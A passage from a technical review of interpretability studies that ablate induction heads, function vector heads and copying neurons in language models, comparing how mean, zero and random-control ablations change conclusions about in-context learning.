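| 1B | Backward snippets | 14.7% | −12.9% | +0.7% |
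| 1B | Both | 14.9% | −8.7% | −4.0% |

In all twelve models, removing the induction heads did more harm than removing random heads. At each size, the model trained only on natural text lost the largest share of its accuracy. Sabry and Belz call these models' induction heads more "load-bearing", meaning that the models need them for their answers, in contrast to heads that merely show the induction pattern. They attribute the difference to the snippets, which they say led the other models to form several interchangeable induction heads, so that losing one matters less.

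Subtracting the effect of removing random heads makes the ranking less clear. At 0.5 billion parameters, the gap between the two ablations is 10.4% for the model trained on natural text, 12.5% for the one trained on both kinds of snippet and 14.1% for the one trained on forward snippets, so the natural-text model no longer ranks first. At one billion parameters it ranks first, with 15.5% against 13.6% for the model trained on backward snippets.

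At the smallest size, the accuracies are too low to support many conclusions. A relative fall of 22.6% from an accuracy of 5.3% is 1.2 percentage points, and removing random heads from the same model raised its accuracy by 0.9 points, which indicates roughly how noisy the results are. The results at one billion parameters are more reliable, since the model trained on natural text lost 3.9 points without its induction heads and 0.8 without random ones. Even there, three of the 19 tasks account for nearly half of the average, and two of those three involve repeating the first item of a list.

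Taking one head from every layer also meant removing many that were hardly induction heads. In the models trained on natural text, Sabry and Belz found positive induction scores for only 3 of the 12 selected heads at the smallest size, 7 of 30 at the middle size and 12 of 30 at the largest. Some of the damage may therefore come from removing heads that do something else.

The paper's main conclusion is that strengthening the induction pattern doesn't make a model depend on it. In the two smaller sizes, snippets made induction heads appear two or three layers earlier, but removing those heads usually reduced accuracy less. At one billion parameters, the model with the stronger pattern also depended on it more. The model trained on natural text had the strongest early induction heads and twice as many heads with a positive score as the model with forward snippets, and it lost the most accuracy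 when its induction heads were removed. The best evidence that a model can have a stronger pattern without depending on it more therefore comes from models that could barely do the tasks. The paper averages its results over three seeds but doesn't make clear whether these are separate training runs.

### Removing the incentive to copy

In the third study, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues took the opposite approach. They trained two one-billion-parameter models with the Pythia design on the same text. They trained one in the ordinary way and, for the other, left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted. They call this method Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

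A token is left out if it and the token before it have already appeared together earlier in the same text:

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

If a text contains "vintage cars" twice, the second "cars" stays in the model's input but is left out of the training loss, so the model isn't trained to predict it. This rule excluded about 32% of the training tokens from the loss.

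The method reduced copying. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model continued repeated sequences of random tokens with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for the Hapax model. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random positions, reached 93.5%, so the loss of training signal alone doesn't explain the drop. During training, 12 of the 128 heads in the ordinary model reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, but only one did in the Hapax model.

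Hapax training removes the reward for copying and also penalizes it. Suppose "vintage cars" occurs in a text, and "vintage" appears again later. If the next word is "cars", it doesn't count towards the loss. If the next word is "wine", it does count, and a model that copied "cars" would be wrong. Copying is therefore wrong whenever it affects the loss, so the model learns to avoid repeating what came before. Şahin and colleagues ablated the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores one at a time and found that six of them had been lowering the probability of the token that an induction head would copy, compared with two in the ordinary model.

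### Few-shot accuracy without strong copying

The team tested both models with five examples in the prompt. In some tasks the answer is a word in the question, so a model can copy it. In 34 others the answer is a word that isn't in the question. The table gives few-shot accuracy in per cent for selected tasks and the average across those 34.

| Task | Ordinary | Hapax |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first of three words | 94.9 | 19.1 |
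| Name the person mentioned in a sentence | 72.0 | 19.9 |
| Country–capital | 29.6 | 42.3 |
| Singular–plural | 63.9 | 76.6 |
| Present–past | 55.3 | 78.2 |
| Sentiment of a text | 64.6 | 17.4 |
| Average of 34 non-copying tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| The same, right answer absent from the examples | 15.1 | 22.1 |

On the copying tasks, the Hapax model did worse than the ordinary model in all but one of the cases where the difference was statistically significant. On the non-copying tasks, the two models did about equally well on average. The Hapax model was better at capitals and at inflecting words, while the ordinary model was better at capitalising whole words and classifying texts.

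The sentiment task explains part of this pattern. Its answer doesn't occur in the text to be classified, but it usually occurs as a label in the examples, so a model can benefit from repeating those labels. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which none of the examples had the right answer as its label. The ordinary model's average fell to 15.1%, and the Hapax model's rose to 22.1%.

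This second test favours the Hapax model, however. Its training taught it to avoid words that have already followed the same token, and in this test those words are always wrong. On the sentiment task, its accuracy rose from 17.4% to 36.8% when the right label was missing from the examples, while the ordinary model's fell from 64.6% to 2.7%. When all five example texts have the same label, it is reasonable to give that label again, so the 2.7% hardly shows a failure to learn from the examples. Tasks such as country–capital are a fairer test because their answers seldom recur in the prompt anyway, though a tendency to avoid repeating "Paris" or "Tokyo" would still help.

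The results are therefore good evidence that a model can learn to do non-copying tasks from examples without forming many strong induction heads, but weaker evidence that it does so better than an ordinary model. Accuracy was also low, averaging about 20% in both models.

The main results come from one training run per method. The team also trained a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, in which the Hapax model averaged 25.2% on the non-copying tasks, compared with 23.0% for the ordinary model. Two further pairs of one-billion-parameter runs, on different hardware and with different numerical precision, showed the same contrast in prefix-matching scores, and few-shot accuracy on non-copying tasks again began to rise at about the same time under both methods. The main finding is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

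### Implications for ablations of ordinary models

An ordinary model may still depend on its induction heads for tasks that a Hapax model, trained without an incentive to copy, learns to do without them. Ablating the heads in the ordinary model tests whether it uses them. If two models are equally accurate but do a task in different ways, ablating their induction heads can greatly reduce accuracy in one and have little effect on the other.

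*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* ablated the two strongest previous-token heads, which supply induction heads with the preceding token. This brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero. The same ablation did less damage to the Hapax model, and less still to a version for which the team had also left out tokens similar to ones it could have copied. The ordinary model thus depended much more on the first step of induction than the others did. This doesn't prove that it depended on induction itself, because information about the previous token has other uses, such as joining word fragments into words.

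In the Hapax model, few-shot accuracy on non-copying tasks depended more on function vector heads than on the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, which fits Yin and Steinhardt's conclusion. But the highest-scoring heads in a Hapax model often suppress copying, so ablating them is not equivalent to ablating induction heads in Llama or Pythia.

The Hapax results also do not contradict Crosbie and Shutova's. Most of Crosbie and Shutova's tasks require a label such as "Foo" that appears several times in the prompt. The closest equivalents in the Hapax evaluation are the classification tasks, on which the Hapax model did far worse than the ordinary model in the standard test. Both results would be expected if copying helps a model give labels it has just seen. However, the Hapax model's learned tendency to avoid repetition could also explain its low scores, so they support this explanation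 only weakly.

Before settling on Hapax, Şahin and colleagues tried other ways to prevent induction heads from forming. In one attempt, they penalised the model for attending to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token. Prefix-matching scores fell, but the model could still copy random sequences because it had learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position. A researcher who ranked that model's heads by prefix-matching score would have missed the ones that copy, and might have concluded from the ablation that the model doesn't need induction.

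In the other attempt, they reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3 during training, which amounts to a repeated ablation that the model can recover from. A model with 160 million parameters ended up with about three times as many induction heads as usual. As long as copying helps predict the training text, a model will replace the heads it loses. A model ablated after training has no chance to do this, so those ablations measure how much it depends on particular heads, not whether it could have learned the task without them.

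## Tasks in which copying gives the answer or misleads

Removing an induction head should lower accuracy when the token it copies is the right answer, and may raise accuracy when that token is wrong. The Hapax results weakly support this, and several research teams have tested both cases in ordinary models.

### Reciting a list of letters

Reciting a list requires exact copying. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) adapted this task, called serial recall, from psychological research on human memory. Each prompt contains ten lists of 14 different capital letters. The first nine lists are each followed by an exact repetition, and the model has to repeat the tenth. Because the letters are in random order, the model can't predict the next one from sequences it learned in training.

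The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B learned the task. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B did not learn it reliably, so the team left them out. The score is the probability that a model, after recalling one letter, continues with the letter that came next in the list. It measures single steps, whereas few-shot accuracy would measure whole lists. Picking one of the other 13 letters at random would score about 0.08.

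The intact instruction-tuned Llama scores 0.98. It scores 0.28 without its top 50 induction heads, about 5% of all its heads, and 0.90 without 50 random heads. Bajaj and colleagues drew the random heads from outside the 300 with the highest prefix-matching scores, so the control removes none of the strong induction heads.

| Model | Heads removed | Induction | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, tuned (intact: 0.97) | 25 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
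| | 50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | 100 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Llama, base (intact: 1.00) | 25 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| | 50 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| | 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, base (intact: 0.97) | 25 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| | 50 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| | 100 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Removing 50 induction heads does more harm than removing 50 random heads in every model. In the tuned Qwen, recall is perfect without the random heads but drops to zero without the induction heads. The results are less consistent when other numbers of heads are removed. Removing 25 random heads from the base Llama appears slightly worse than removing 25 induction heads, but the scores vary so much between the 50 prompts that the difference of 0.08 could easily be noise. Removing 100 random heads ruins recall in the tuned Qwen, so ablating that many heads probably damages the model in general.

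It is also unclear how well the ranking separates induction heads from the rest. The prefix-matching score across all heads in the base Llama-3.1-8B averages 0.34, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. Crosbie and Shutova found that just 3% of heads reach 0.3 in Llama-3-8B, a close relative, so the two teams almost certainly computed different quantities. The contrast with random heads at 50 suggests that the ranking still identifies heads that matter for recitation.

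The team also ran a simpler test without examples on all four models. They showed each model 500 common words in random order, repeated one word from the middle, and recorded the probability of the word that had followed it. In the base Gemma, removing the top 100 induction heads lowered this probability from 0.071 to 0.002, equal to an even spread over all 500 words. Removing 100 random heads lowered it almost as far, to 0.005. In the other models, however, removing random heads raised it, perhaps because some of those heads normally work against copying.

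### Removing one head from small models

In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tested whether a single induction head can matter on its own. He zero-ablated the head with the highest prefix-matching score in each of eight small models, then measured how well the model completed a repeated artificial sequence. The prompts don't contain a task to infer, so this test measures copy completion rather than few-shot accuracy.

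For comparison, he ablated 24 random heads one at a time, and then the MLP in the same layer as the induction head. In the table, positive changes mean worse copying. The last column shows how many standard deviations the induction head's effect is above the average effect of a random head.

| Model | Change without the head | Change without the MLP | Distance from random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
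| DistilGPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| OPT-125M | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| OPT-350M | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Pythia 70M | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
| Pythia 160M | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

The effect is statistically significant in OPT-125M, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M. In each, removing the induction head did more harm than removing any of the 24 random heads, so the p-value is 1/25 (0.04), the lowest this test allows. Across eight models, we would expect about 0.3 such results by chance, so three are unlikely to be a coincidence. In the GPT-2 models, removing the top head had little or no effect.

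Saldaña Ulloa writes that removing the MLP has an effect comparable to or larger than that of removing the head. This is true of the five models without a significant result. In OPT-125M, removing the head did about three times as much harm as removing the MLP, and in Pythia 160M about two and a half times as much. In Pythia 410M, removing the MLP changed the score more than removing the head did, but toward better copying.

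All these changes are small compared with the scores, which lie between −11 and −18 in the intact models. Even in Pythia 160M, ablating the top head changes the score by only 9%. Other induction heads probably make up for most of what the ablated head contributed.

The top induction head in Pythia 160M seems to play no part in recognising spelling. The intact model predicts real words better than impossible letter strings by 4.32 bits per byte, and the gap was 4.36 after the same ablation.

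### Copying tokens and copying words

A model can copy meaningful text in units longer than a token. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues distinguish token induction heads, which copy the next token, from concept induction heads, which copy a whole word or name at once. They take the idea from research on reading. Some people with brain injuries can no longer sound out a word but still grasp its meaning, and one such patient read "canary" as "parrot".

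To find concept induction heads, they use words that consist of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which a model may split into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt consists of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, and then "w". They record a head's output at the token just before the second "w". An ordinary induction head would be promoting "w" at that point. Next they replace the first half of the prompt with other random tokens, so that "waxwing" no longer occurs in it, and insert the recorded output at the same position. If the probability of "ax" rises one step later, the head was probably carrying more than the next token. The concept copying score of head $h$ is the average rise over 1,024 words and names:

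$$C_h = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \Big( P(c_2 \mid \tilde p,\ a_h := a_h^{\text{clean}}) - P(c_2 \mid \tilde p) \Big)$$

Here $c_2$ is the second token of the word, $\tilde p$ is the altered prompt and $a_h^{\text{clean}}$ is the recorded output. The token copying score uses random tokens instead of words and measures the same rise for the very next token. Both scores measure a head's effect on the model's predictions, unlike the prefix-matching score. In Llama 2, the token copying score has a correlation of 0.63 with attention to the next token on random sequences, so the two measures are high for many of the same heads but rank them differently.

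Feucht and colleagues tested the heads on pairs of lists. For example, a prompt gives ten French words and the first nine English translations, and the model has to supply the tenth. Since the prompt already contains nine solved pairs, this is a few-shot task in a different layout. In other tasks, the model had to give synonyms, antonyms or capitalized versions of the words, or exactly copy a list of English words or random tokens. The team mean-ablated the top heads in each ranking and plotted accuracy as a share of the intact model's. The results for Llama 2 were as follows.

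| Task | Token induction heads removed | Concept induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | fails | unaffected |
| Copying English words | unaffected | unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | unaffected | falls |

Each type of head is necessary for one kind of task and unused in the other. Models can still copy English words after either ablation because either type of head is enough, so neither experiment alone would show that copying heads are involved. The contrast is weaker for single-token words, where the next token is also the next word.

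The ablated models also began to paraphrase. The team removed Llama 2's top 32 token induction heads, about 3% of its heads, and asked it to copy a sentence. The model changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and left out a phrase, but kept most of the meaning. Llama-3-8B, asked to copy a short Python loop, wrote an equivalent one-line expression. The team chose 32 because removing more heads could stop the models from copying at all. These are single examples, but a test of exact copying would not distinguish such paraphrases from other errors.

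Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved much like Llama 2, but in Pythia 6.9B, removing the token induction heads also lowered accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suggest that the two types of head may be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on far less data than the other models. Yin and Steinhardt's null result for the same model need not conflict with this, because their experiment, unlike this one, spared the top function vector heads.

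Function vector heads also make the results for concept induction heads harder to interpret. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score also has the highest function vector score, by a large margin. Removing the top concept induction heads therefore also removes the strongest function vector head, so some of the lost translation accuracy may come from the model failing to identify the task. This problem doesn't affect the finding about token induction heads, because removing them left translation in Llama 2 intact.

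### Examples with wrong labels

Copying misleads a model when the examples are wrong. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models examples with systematically swapped labels. For instance, every news article about sport might be labelled "Business" and every one about business "Science". They used 14 classification datasets and up to 40 examples per prompt.

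With 40 examples, GPT-J classified 65.5% of the queries correctly when the examples' labels were correct and 37.4% when they were swapped. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the swapped label in particular, so it was not just confused. Predictions read out from its intermediate layers were about equally accurate with correct and swapped labels up to layer 13, after which their accuracy diverged. Zeroing all attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy with swapped labels to 47.6%, while zeroing the MLPs there raised it only to 38.0%. The harmful copying therefore seemed to happen mainly in the later attention heads.

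Halawi and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible, which they call false induction heads. Such a head attends from the query to the labels of earlier examples of the same class and makes those labels more likely. They ranked heads by

$$\sum_{i:\, c_i = c} a(x \to y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i:\, c_i \neq c} a(x \to y_i)$$

where $a(x \to y_i)$ is the attention from the query to the label of example $i$, $c$ and $c_i$ are the true classes of the query and the example, and $K$ is the number of labels. Suppose there are three labels and a head gives half of its attention to labels of the query's own class and 20% to the others. It scores 0.5 − 0.2/2 = 0.4. They call this a prefix-matching score, but it differs from the usual one because it requires the head to recognise that "beet" and "garlic" belong together. A head could rank high on one score and low on the other.

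They computed the score on a toy task with plants, sports and animals, then zero-ablated GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total. Averaged over the 14 datasets, the ablation closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with swapped labels, while ablating five random heads had little effect. Accuracy with correct labels fell by only 1.3 points on average, but by 6 points on ETHOS, the hate speech dataset.

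The five heads can't be the whole mechanism, since more than 60% of the gap remained. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* later identified two more groups of heads that help a model follow false examples, including heads that pass on information about the previous token. Halawi and colleagues point out that zero ablation can lower accuracy by itself, which would hide some of the benefit of removing the heads.

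Whether these heads do harm depends on what counts as the right answer. The swapped labels are consistent within each prompt, so a model that answers "Business" for a sports article has learned what the examples show. The experiment scores answers against the true classes, so this counts as an error. If it scored them against the swapped labels, removing the same heads would probably look harmful.

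### Pruning neurons that favour copying

Correct examples can also mislead when their answers don't fit the query. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, use a vowel-counting task. The prompt gives 2 for "dolphin" and 5 for "beautiful" and asks about "octopus", which has 3. A model that answers 2 or 5 makes what they call a copying error, a wrong answer that matches one of the example answers.

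They looked for the source of these errors in neurons, not attention heads. In their method, a neuron is a single unit of a weight matrix, much smaller than a head, and they prune it by setting its weights to zero. The method also works on Mamba, a type of model that has no attention heads. The results therefore aren't evidence from ablating induction heads, though they show what may happen when a model becomes less likely to copy.

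The team raised each neuron's weights step by step from zero to their normal values and added up how much each step shifted the model between the right answer and the copied ones. They averaged the results over 300 vowel-counting prompts. They used another 100 prompts to choose which part of the model to prune and what share of its neurons to remove, between 1% and 10%. They then tested the pruned model on other tasks without choosing new neurons. The table gives few-shot accuracy in per cent for two of these tasks.

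| Model and task | Examples | Intact | Copying neurons pruned | Random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, antonyms | 1 | 20 | 29 | 20 |
| OPT-350M, antonyms | 4 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| OPT-350M, capital letters | 1 | 24 | 51 | 23 |
| OPT-350M, capital letters | 4 | 92 | 97 | 92 |
| GPT-2 Small, antonyms | 1 | 6 | 19 | 8 |
| GPT-2 Small, antonyms | 4 | 11 | 25 | 13 |
| GPT-2 Small, capital letters | 1 | 24 | 53 | 34 |
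| GPT-2 Small, capital letters | 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The gains are largest when a model has only one example. On the capital letters task, OPT-350M gains 27 points with one example and 5 with four. Random pruning usually changes accuracy little, but it raises GPT-2 Small's accuracy on this task by 10 points, so part of that model's 29-point gain may be unrelated to copying. Larger models benefit less. On a separate benchmark, Llama-3-8B improved by zero to three points in each of six categories.

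Two of those six categories test exact copying, and accuracy rose in both, from 57% to 59% and from 87% to 89%. If pruning had only weakened the ability to copy, these scores should have fallen. The pruned neurons may instead make a model copy when it has not identified the task. Ali and colleagues found some support for this when they extracted vectors that represent the task from models with and without pruning. The vectors from the pruned models led to more correct answers.

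### When copying is necessary, idle or harmful

A simple sum shows how the same heads can have opposite effects on accuracy. Let $k$ be the support that the rest of the model gives to the right answer over its strongest rival, and let $c$ be the strength with which copying heads promote a label from the prompt. The right answer's lead is

$$d = k + s\,c$$

where $s$ is 1 if the copied label is right and −1 if the rival is the copied label. The model answers correctly when $d$ is positive, and has to guess when it is zero. Removing the copying heads sets $c$ to zero. In the following table $c$ is 2 throughout, and the values of $k$ are invented.

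| Situation | $k$ | $s$ | Lead with the heads | Lead without them | Effect of the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct examples, labels "Foo" and "Bar" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | necessary |
| Correct examples, meaningful labels | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | idle |
| Swapped examples, meaningful labels | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | harmful |
| Answer not in the prompt, task clear | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | idle |
| Answer not in the prompt, task unclear | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | harmful |

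The first two rows correspond to the two ways Crosbie and Shutova labelled film reviews. Ablating induction heads reduced Llama's accuracy much more when the labels were meaningless. The third row corresponds to the experiment with swapped labels. Halawi and colleagues also replaced the labels of film reviews with "A" and "B". When the examples had swapped labels, predictions from GPT-J's intermediate layers were better than chance with the usual labels but not with "A" and "B". This fits the sum, in which $k$ is zero for arbitrary labels.

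The last two rows differ only in how well the model has learned the task. This difference could explain why Ali and colleagues saw more copying errors in smaller models and the largest gains with a single example. A copying head that reduces the right answer's lead from 3 to 1 does not change few-shot accuracy, though it makes the model less confident. Ablating such heads can therefore leave accuracy unchanged even if they were pushing the model towards a wrong answer.

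The sum treats $c$ as fixed, but how much a model copies depends on the prompt. In Bajaj and colleagues' test, the base Llama-3.1-8B gave the next word a probability of only 0.001 after a single repeated word among 500, and removing induction heads barely changed that probability. When the prompt contained examples of recitation, the same model recited letters almost perfectly, and removing those heads severely impaired its recitation.

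## How the method of ablation affects the result

Copying heads matter more for some prompts than for others, but the measured effect of disabling them may also depend on the method. The main studies disable heads in different ways, remove different numbers of them, and use different random heads for comparison.

| Study | What happens to a head | Heads removed | Source of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
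| Crosbie and Shutova, main results | Output replaced with its average over MNLI texts | 1% and 3% | The same layers |
| Crosbie and Shutova, appendix | Output set to zero | 1% and 3% | Any layer except the last |
| Yin and Steinhardt | Output replaced with its average over few-shot tasks | 1% to 20% | Apparently the whole model |
| Bajaj and colleagues | All attention blocked | 1 to 300 heads | Heads outside the top 300 by induction score |
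| Sabry and Belz | Output set to zero | One per layer | One per layer |

### What zeroing removes

A head's output on a prompt $p$ is the sum of its average and a deviation from that average:

$$a(p) = \bar{a} + \delta(p)$$

Mean ablation removes only the deviation $\delta(p)$, the part of the head's output that depends on the prompt. Zero ablation also removes the constant $\bar{a}$. Training adjusted the later layers to work with that constant present, so removing it can make them fail even if they don't use the deviation.

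Suppose a head outputs 3.5 when the right answer is "Foo" and 2.5 when it is "Bar", so its average is 3. A later layer subtracts 3 from this output and adds the evidence from the rest of the model, which is 0.8 for "Foo" prompts and −0.8 for "Bar" prompts. The model answers "Foo" if the total is positive and "Bar" if it is negative.

| Treatment | Head's output | Total, "Foo" prompt | Total, "Bar" prompt | Accuracy |
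|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.5 or 2.5 | 1.3 | −1.3 | 100% |
| Mean ablation | 3 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 100% |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2.2 | −3.8 | 50% |

Mean ablation does not reduce accuracy, because the rest of the model can distinguish the two classes without this head. Zero ablation makes the model answer "Bar" every time. A researcher who used only zero ablation would wrongly conclude that the model needs this head to distinguish the classes, when the model only needs the constant 3 that mean ablation preserves.

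Yin and Steinhardt prefer mean ablation because setting a head's output to zero can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, and the resulting errors are weak evidence about the head's function. They cite *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024), which compared ways of corrupting a model's input and found that the choice can change which components appear important.

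An average can be unnatural too. The head in the example never outputs exactly 3 on any prompt. In *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) propose using the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[L(p;\, a)\big]$$

where $L(p; a)$ is the loss on prompt $p$ when the constant $a$ replaces the head's output. Zero and the mean are both constants, so on the same prompts neither can give a lower average loss than $a^{*}$. Any loss that remains under $a^{*}$ is one that no fixed replacement could have avoided. Neither Crosbie and Shutova nor Yin and Steinhardt used this method, so their results may include some harm that comes from a poor choice of constant.

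### Which texts supply the average

Mean ablation also depends on which texts the experimenter averages over. Crosbie and Shutova used MNLI premises, which contain no solved examples or labels, and joined them into 500 samples of 3,000 tokens each, longer than any of their prompts. They then cut the recorded averages to the length of each prompt, which implies a separate average for every position.

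An average over few-shot prompts, such as Yin and Steinhardt's, may preserve what those prompts have in common, for instance that a short answer should follow the last colon. An average over MNLI would mostly lose this information. Suppose the head in the example averages 3 on few-shot prompts but only 1 on ordinary prose. Replacing its output with 1 gives totals of −1.2 and −2.8, so the model always answers "Bar", as it did after zero ablation. If its output is replaced with 3 instead, the model gets every answer right.

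Other researchers have deliberately kept information about the format. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small works out who receives something in a sentence. According to Crosbie and Shutova, the study replaced heads' outputs with averages over sentences in which the recipient was a random name. This removes information about the particular name but keeps the sentence pattern. For few-shot tests, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* likewise uses each head's average output at the last token across 29 few-shot tasks.

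Yin and Steinhardt's average is plausibly the less disruptive replacement for few-shot prompts. If induction heads mainly supply information about the format, and function vector heads about the task, a few-shot average would hide more of the induction heads' contribution. This is an inference, because neither paper compared averages from different reference texts. Zero ablation needs no reference texts, and both papers include it as a check.

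### Do the results hold with another method?

Crosbie and Shutova initially used zero ablation and report full results for it in an appendix. The table compares percentage accuracy after the two kinds of ablation. The prompt contains 20 examples for the four-class task and ten for the others.

| Model and task | Intact | 1%, mean | 1%, zero | 3%, mean | 3%, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 59.5 | 51.5 | 54.3 |
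| Llama, recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 52.9 | 58.1 |
| Llama, word pairs, two classes | 99.4 | 96.2 | 96.4 | 69.4 | 79.2 |
| Llama, word pairs, four classes | 78.3 | 55.2 | 59.7 | 40.8 | 44.8 |
| InternLM2, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 73.2 | 72.5 | 68.7 |
| InternLM2, word pairs, two classes | 95.6 | 90.0 | 91.7 | 89.1 | 85.7 |
| InternLM2, word pairs, four classes | 77.3 | 67.9 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 37.3 |

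When 1% of the heads were ablated, the two methods of replacing their outputs gave almost the same accuracy. Across all the letter and word tasks, the largest difference was 4.5 points in Llama and 1.7 points in InternLM2. The constant part of these heads' outputs therefore matters little for these tasks.

The two methods differ more when 3% of the heads are ablated, but neither is consistently more harmful. In Llama, mean ablation does more harm on most tasks, by about ten points on the word pairs with two classes. In InternLM2, zero ablation tends to do slightly more harm. These results are a reason not to treat mean ablation as a milder version of zero ablation. A head's average output on MNLI may push later layers towards a wrong answer, whereas a zero adds nothing.

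The absolute differences are also small on ordinary language tasks, but they can change the conclusion for an individual task. The next table shows the benefit of ten examples for Llama, in percentage points, after removing the top 1% of induction heads.

| Task | Intact | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 22.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| ETHOS | 10.2 | 10.6 | 8.2 |
| WIC | 10.2 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
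| RTE | 8.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| SST-2 | 2.2 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| BoolQ | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

On SST-2, mean ablation reduces the benefit of the examples by 113%, while zero ablation reduces it by about 64%. The examples still help a little under zero ablation, so the model does worse with examples than without them only under mean ablation. On ETHOS, mean ablation slightly increases the benefit, which made ETHOS the main exception to the hypothesis, but zero ablation reduces it by a fifth. With 3% of the heads removed, however, the benefit on ETHOS is higher than in the intact model under both methods. The large loss on SUBJ is the most reliable of these results.

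Accuracy with unrelated labels also drops sharply under both methods of ablation. With 1% of its induction heads removed, Llama classifies 70.7% of the SST-2 reviews correctly under mean ablation and 72.8% under zero ablation, down from 94.0%.

Yin and Steinhardt state that their findings also hold when they replace a head's output with zeros or another head's output instead of the average, but they show these two checks only as curves, without numerical values. They also don't say whether the checks left the top heads of the other type intact, as their central comparison does. It is therefore less certain that the central comparison holds across ablation methods than that the plain ranking does.

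Bajaj and colleagues also compared "zero" and "mean" ablation, but they changed attention scores instead of outputs. Their zero ablation blocks the head from attending to anything. Their mean ablation gives every score the same value, so the head spreads its attention evenly over the text. The head then can't pick out the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token, but its output still reflects the words in the prompt, unlike the fixed vector used by the other two teams. On the test with 500 random words, both methods weakened the tendency to continue with the next word. Mean ablation weakened it less, possibly because the head still passes on some information.

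The method of ablation alone is unlikely to explain the conflict over induction heads, since each team reports broadly the same findings whether it replaces the heads' outputs with zeros or with averages. The two papers also agree when no heads are excluded from ablation. They diverge when Yin and Steinhardt exclude the top function vector heads, which changes the set of heads being ablated. A stricter test would apply one method, with and without this exclusion, to the same model and tasks.

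### Random heads from the same layers or the whole model

The choice of random control can change an estimate more than the choice between zero and mean ablation. Crosbie and Shutova chose control heads from the same layers as the induction heads for mean ablation, but from any layer except the last for zero ablation. The table shows the drop in Llama's accuracy under each control, in percentage points, with negative numbers for increases.

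| Task | 1%, same layers, mean | 1%, any layer, zero | 3%, same layers, mean | 3%, any layer, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 5.4 | 1.0 | 11.6 | 0.1 |
| Recursion | 5.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 | −0.9 |
| Centre-embedding | 5.8 | −1.2 | 8.9 | 0.1 |
| Fruit and furniture pairs, four classes | 1.8 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| Vegetable and body-part pairs, four classes | 5.3 | 10.2 | 12.7 | 9.8 |

On the repetition task, removing a random 3% of heads lowers performance by 11.6 points with mean ablation but hardly at all with zero ablation. Removing the induction heads does slightly less harm with zero ablation than with mean ablation. But after subtracting the loss from random removal, the loss attributable to induction heads is larger with zero ablation (36.9 points) than with mean ablation (28.2 points).

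The four-class tasks show the reverse at 1%. For the fruit and furniture pairs, the loss beyond the control is 21.3 points with mean ablation and 12.2 with zero ablation. Induction heads matter more than random heads in both cases, but the size of the difference is much less certain than either table alone suggests. Because Crosbie and Shutova changed the replacement and the source of the control heads together, we can't tell from their results how much each change contributed. In InternLM2, the two controls differ by no more than about one point on the letter tasks with ten examples.

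Choosing control heads from the same layers as the induction heads ensures that the result isn't due to those layers being generally important, but some of the control heads may then be weaker induction heads. Because Llama's heads share parameters in groups, a control head may also closely resemble the induction head next to it. In either case, ablating the control heads would reduce accuracy more, which would make the induction heads seem less important by comparison. Drawing control heads from the whole model avoids most of these similar heads, but it can't separate the importance of a head from the importance of its layer.

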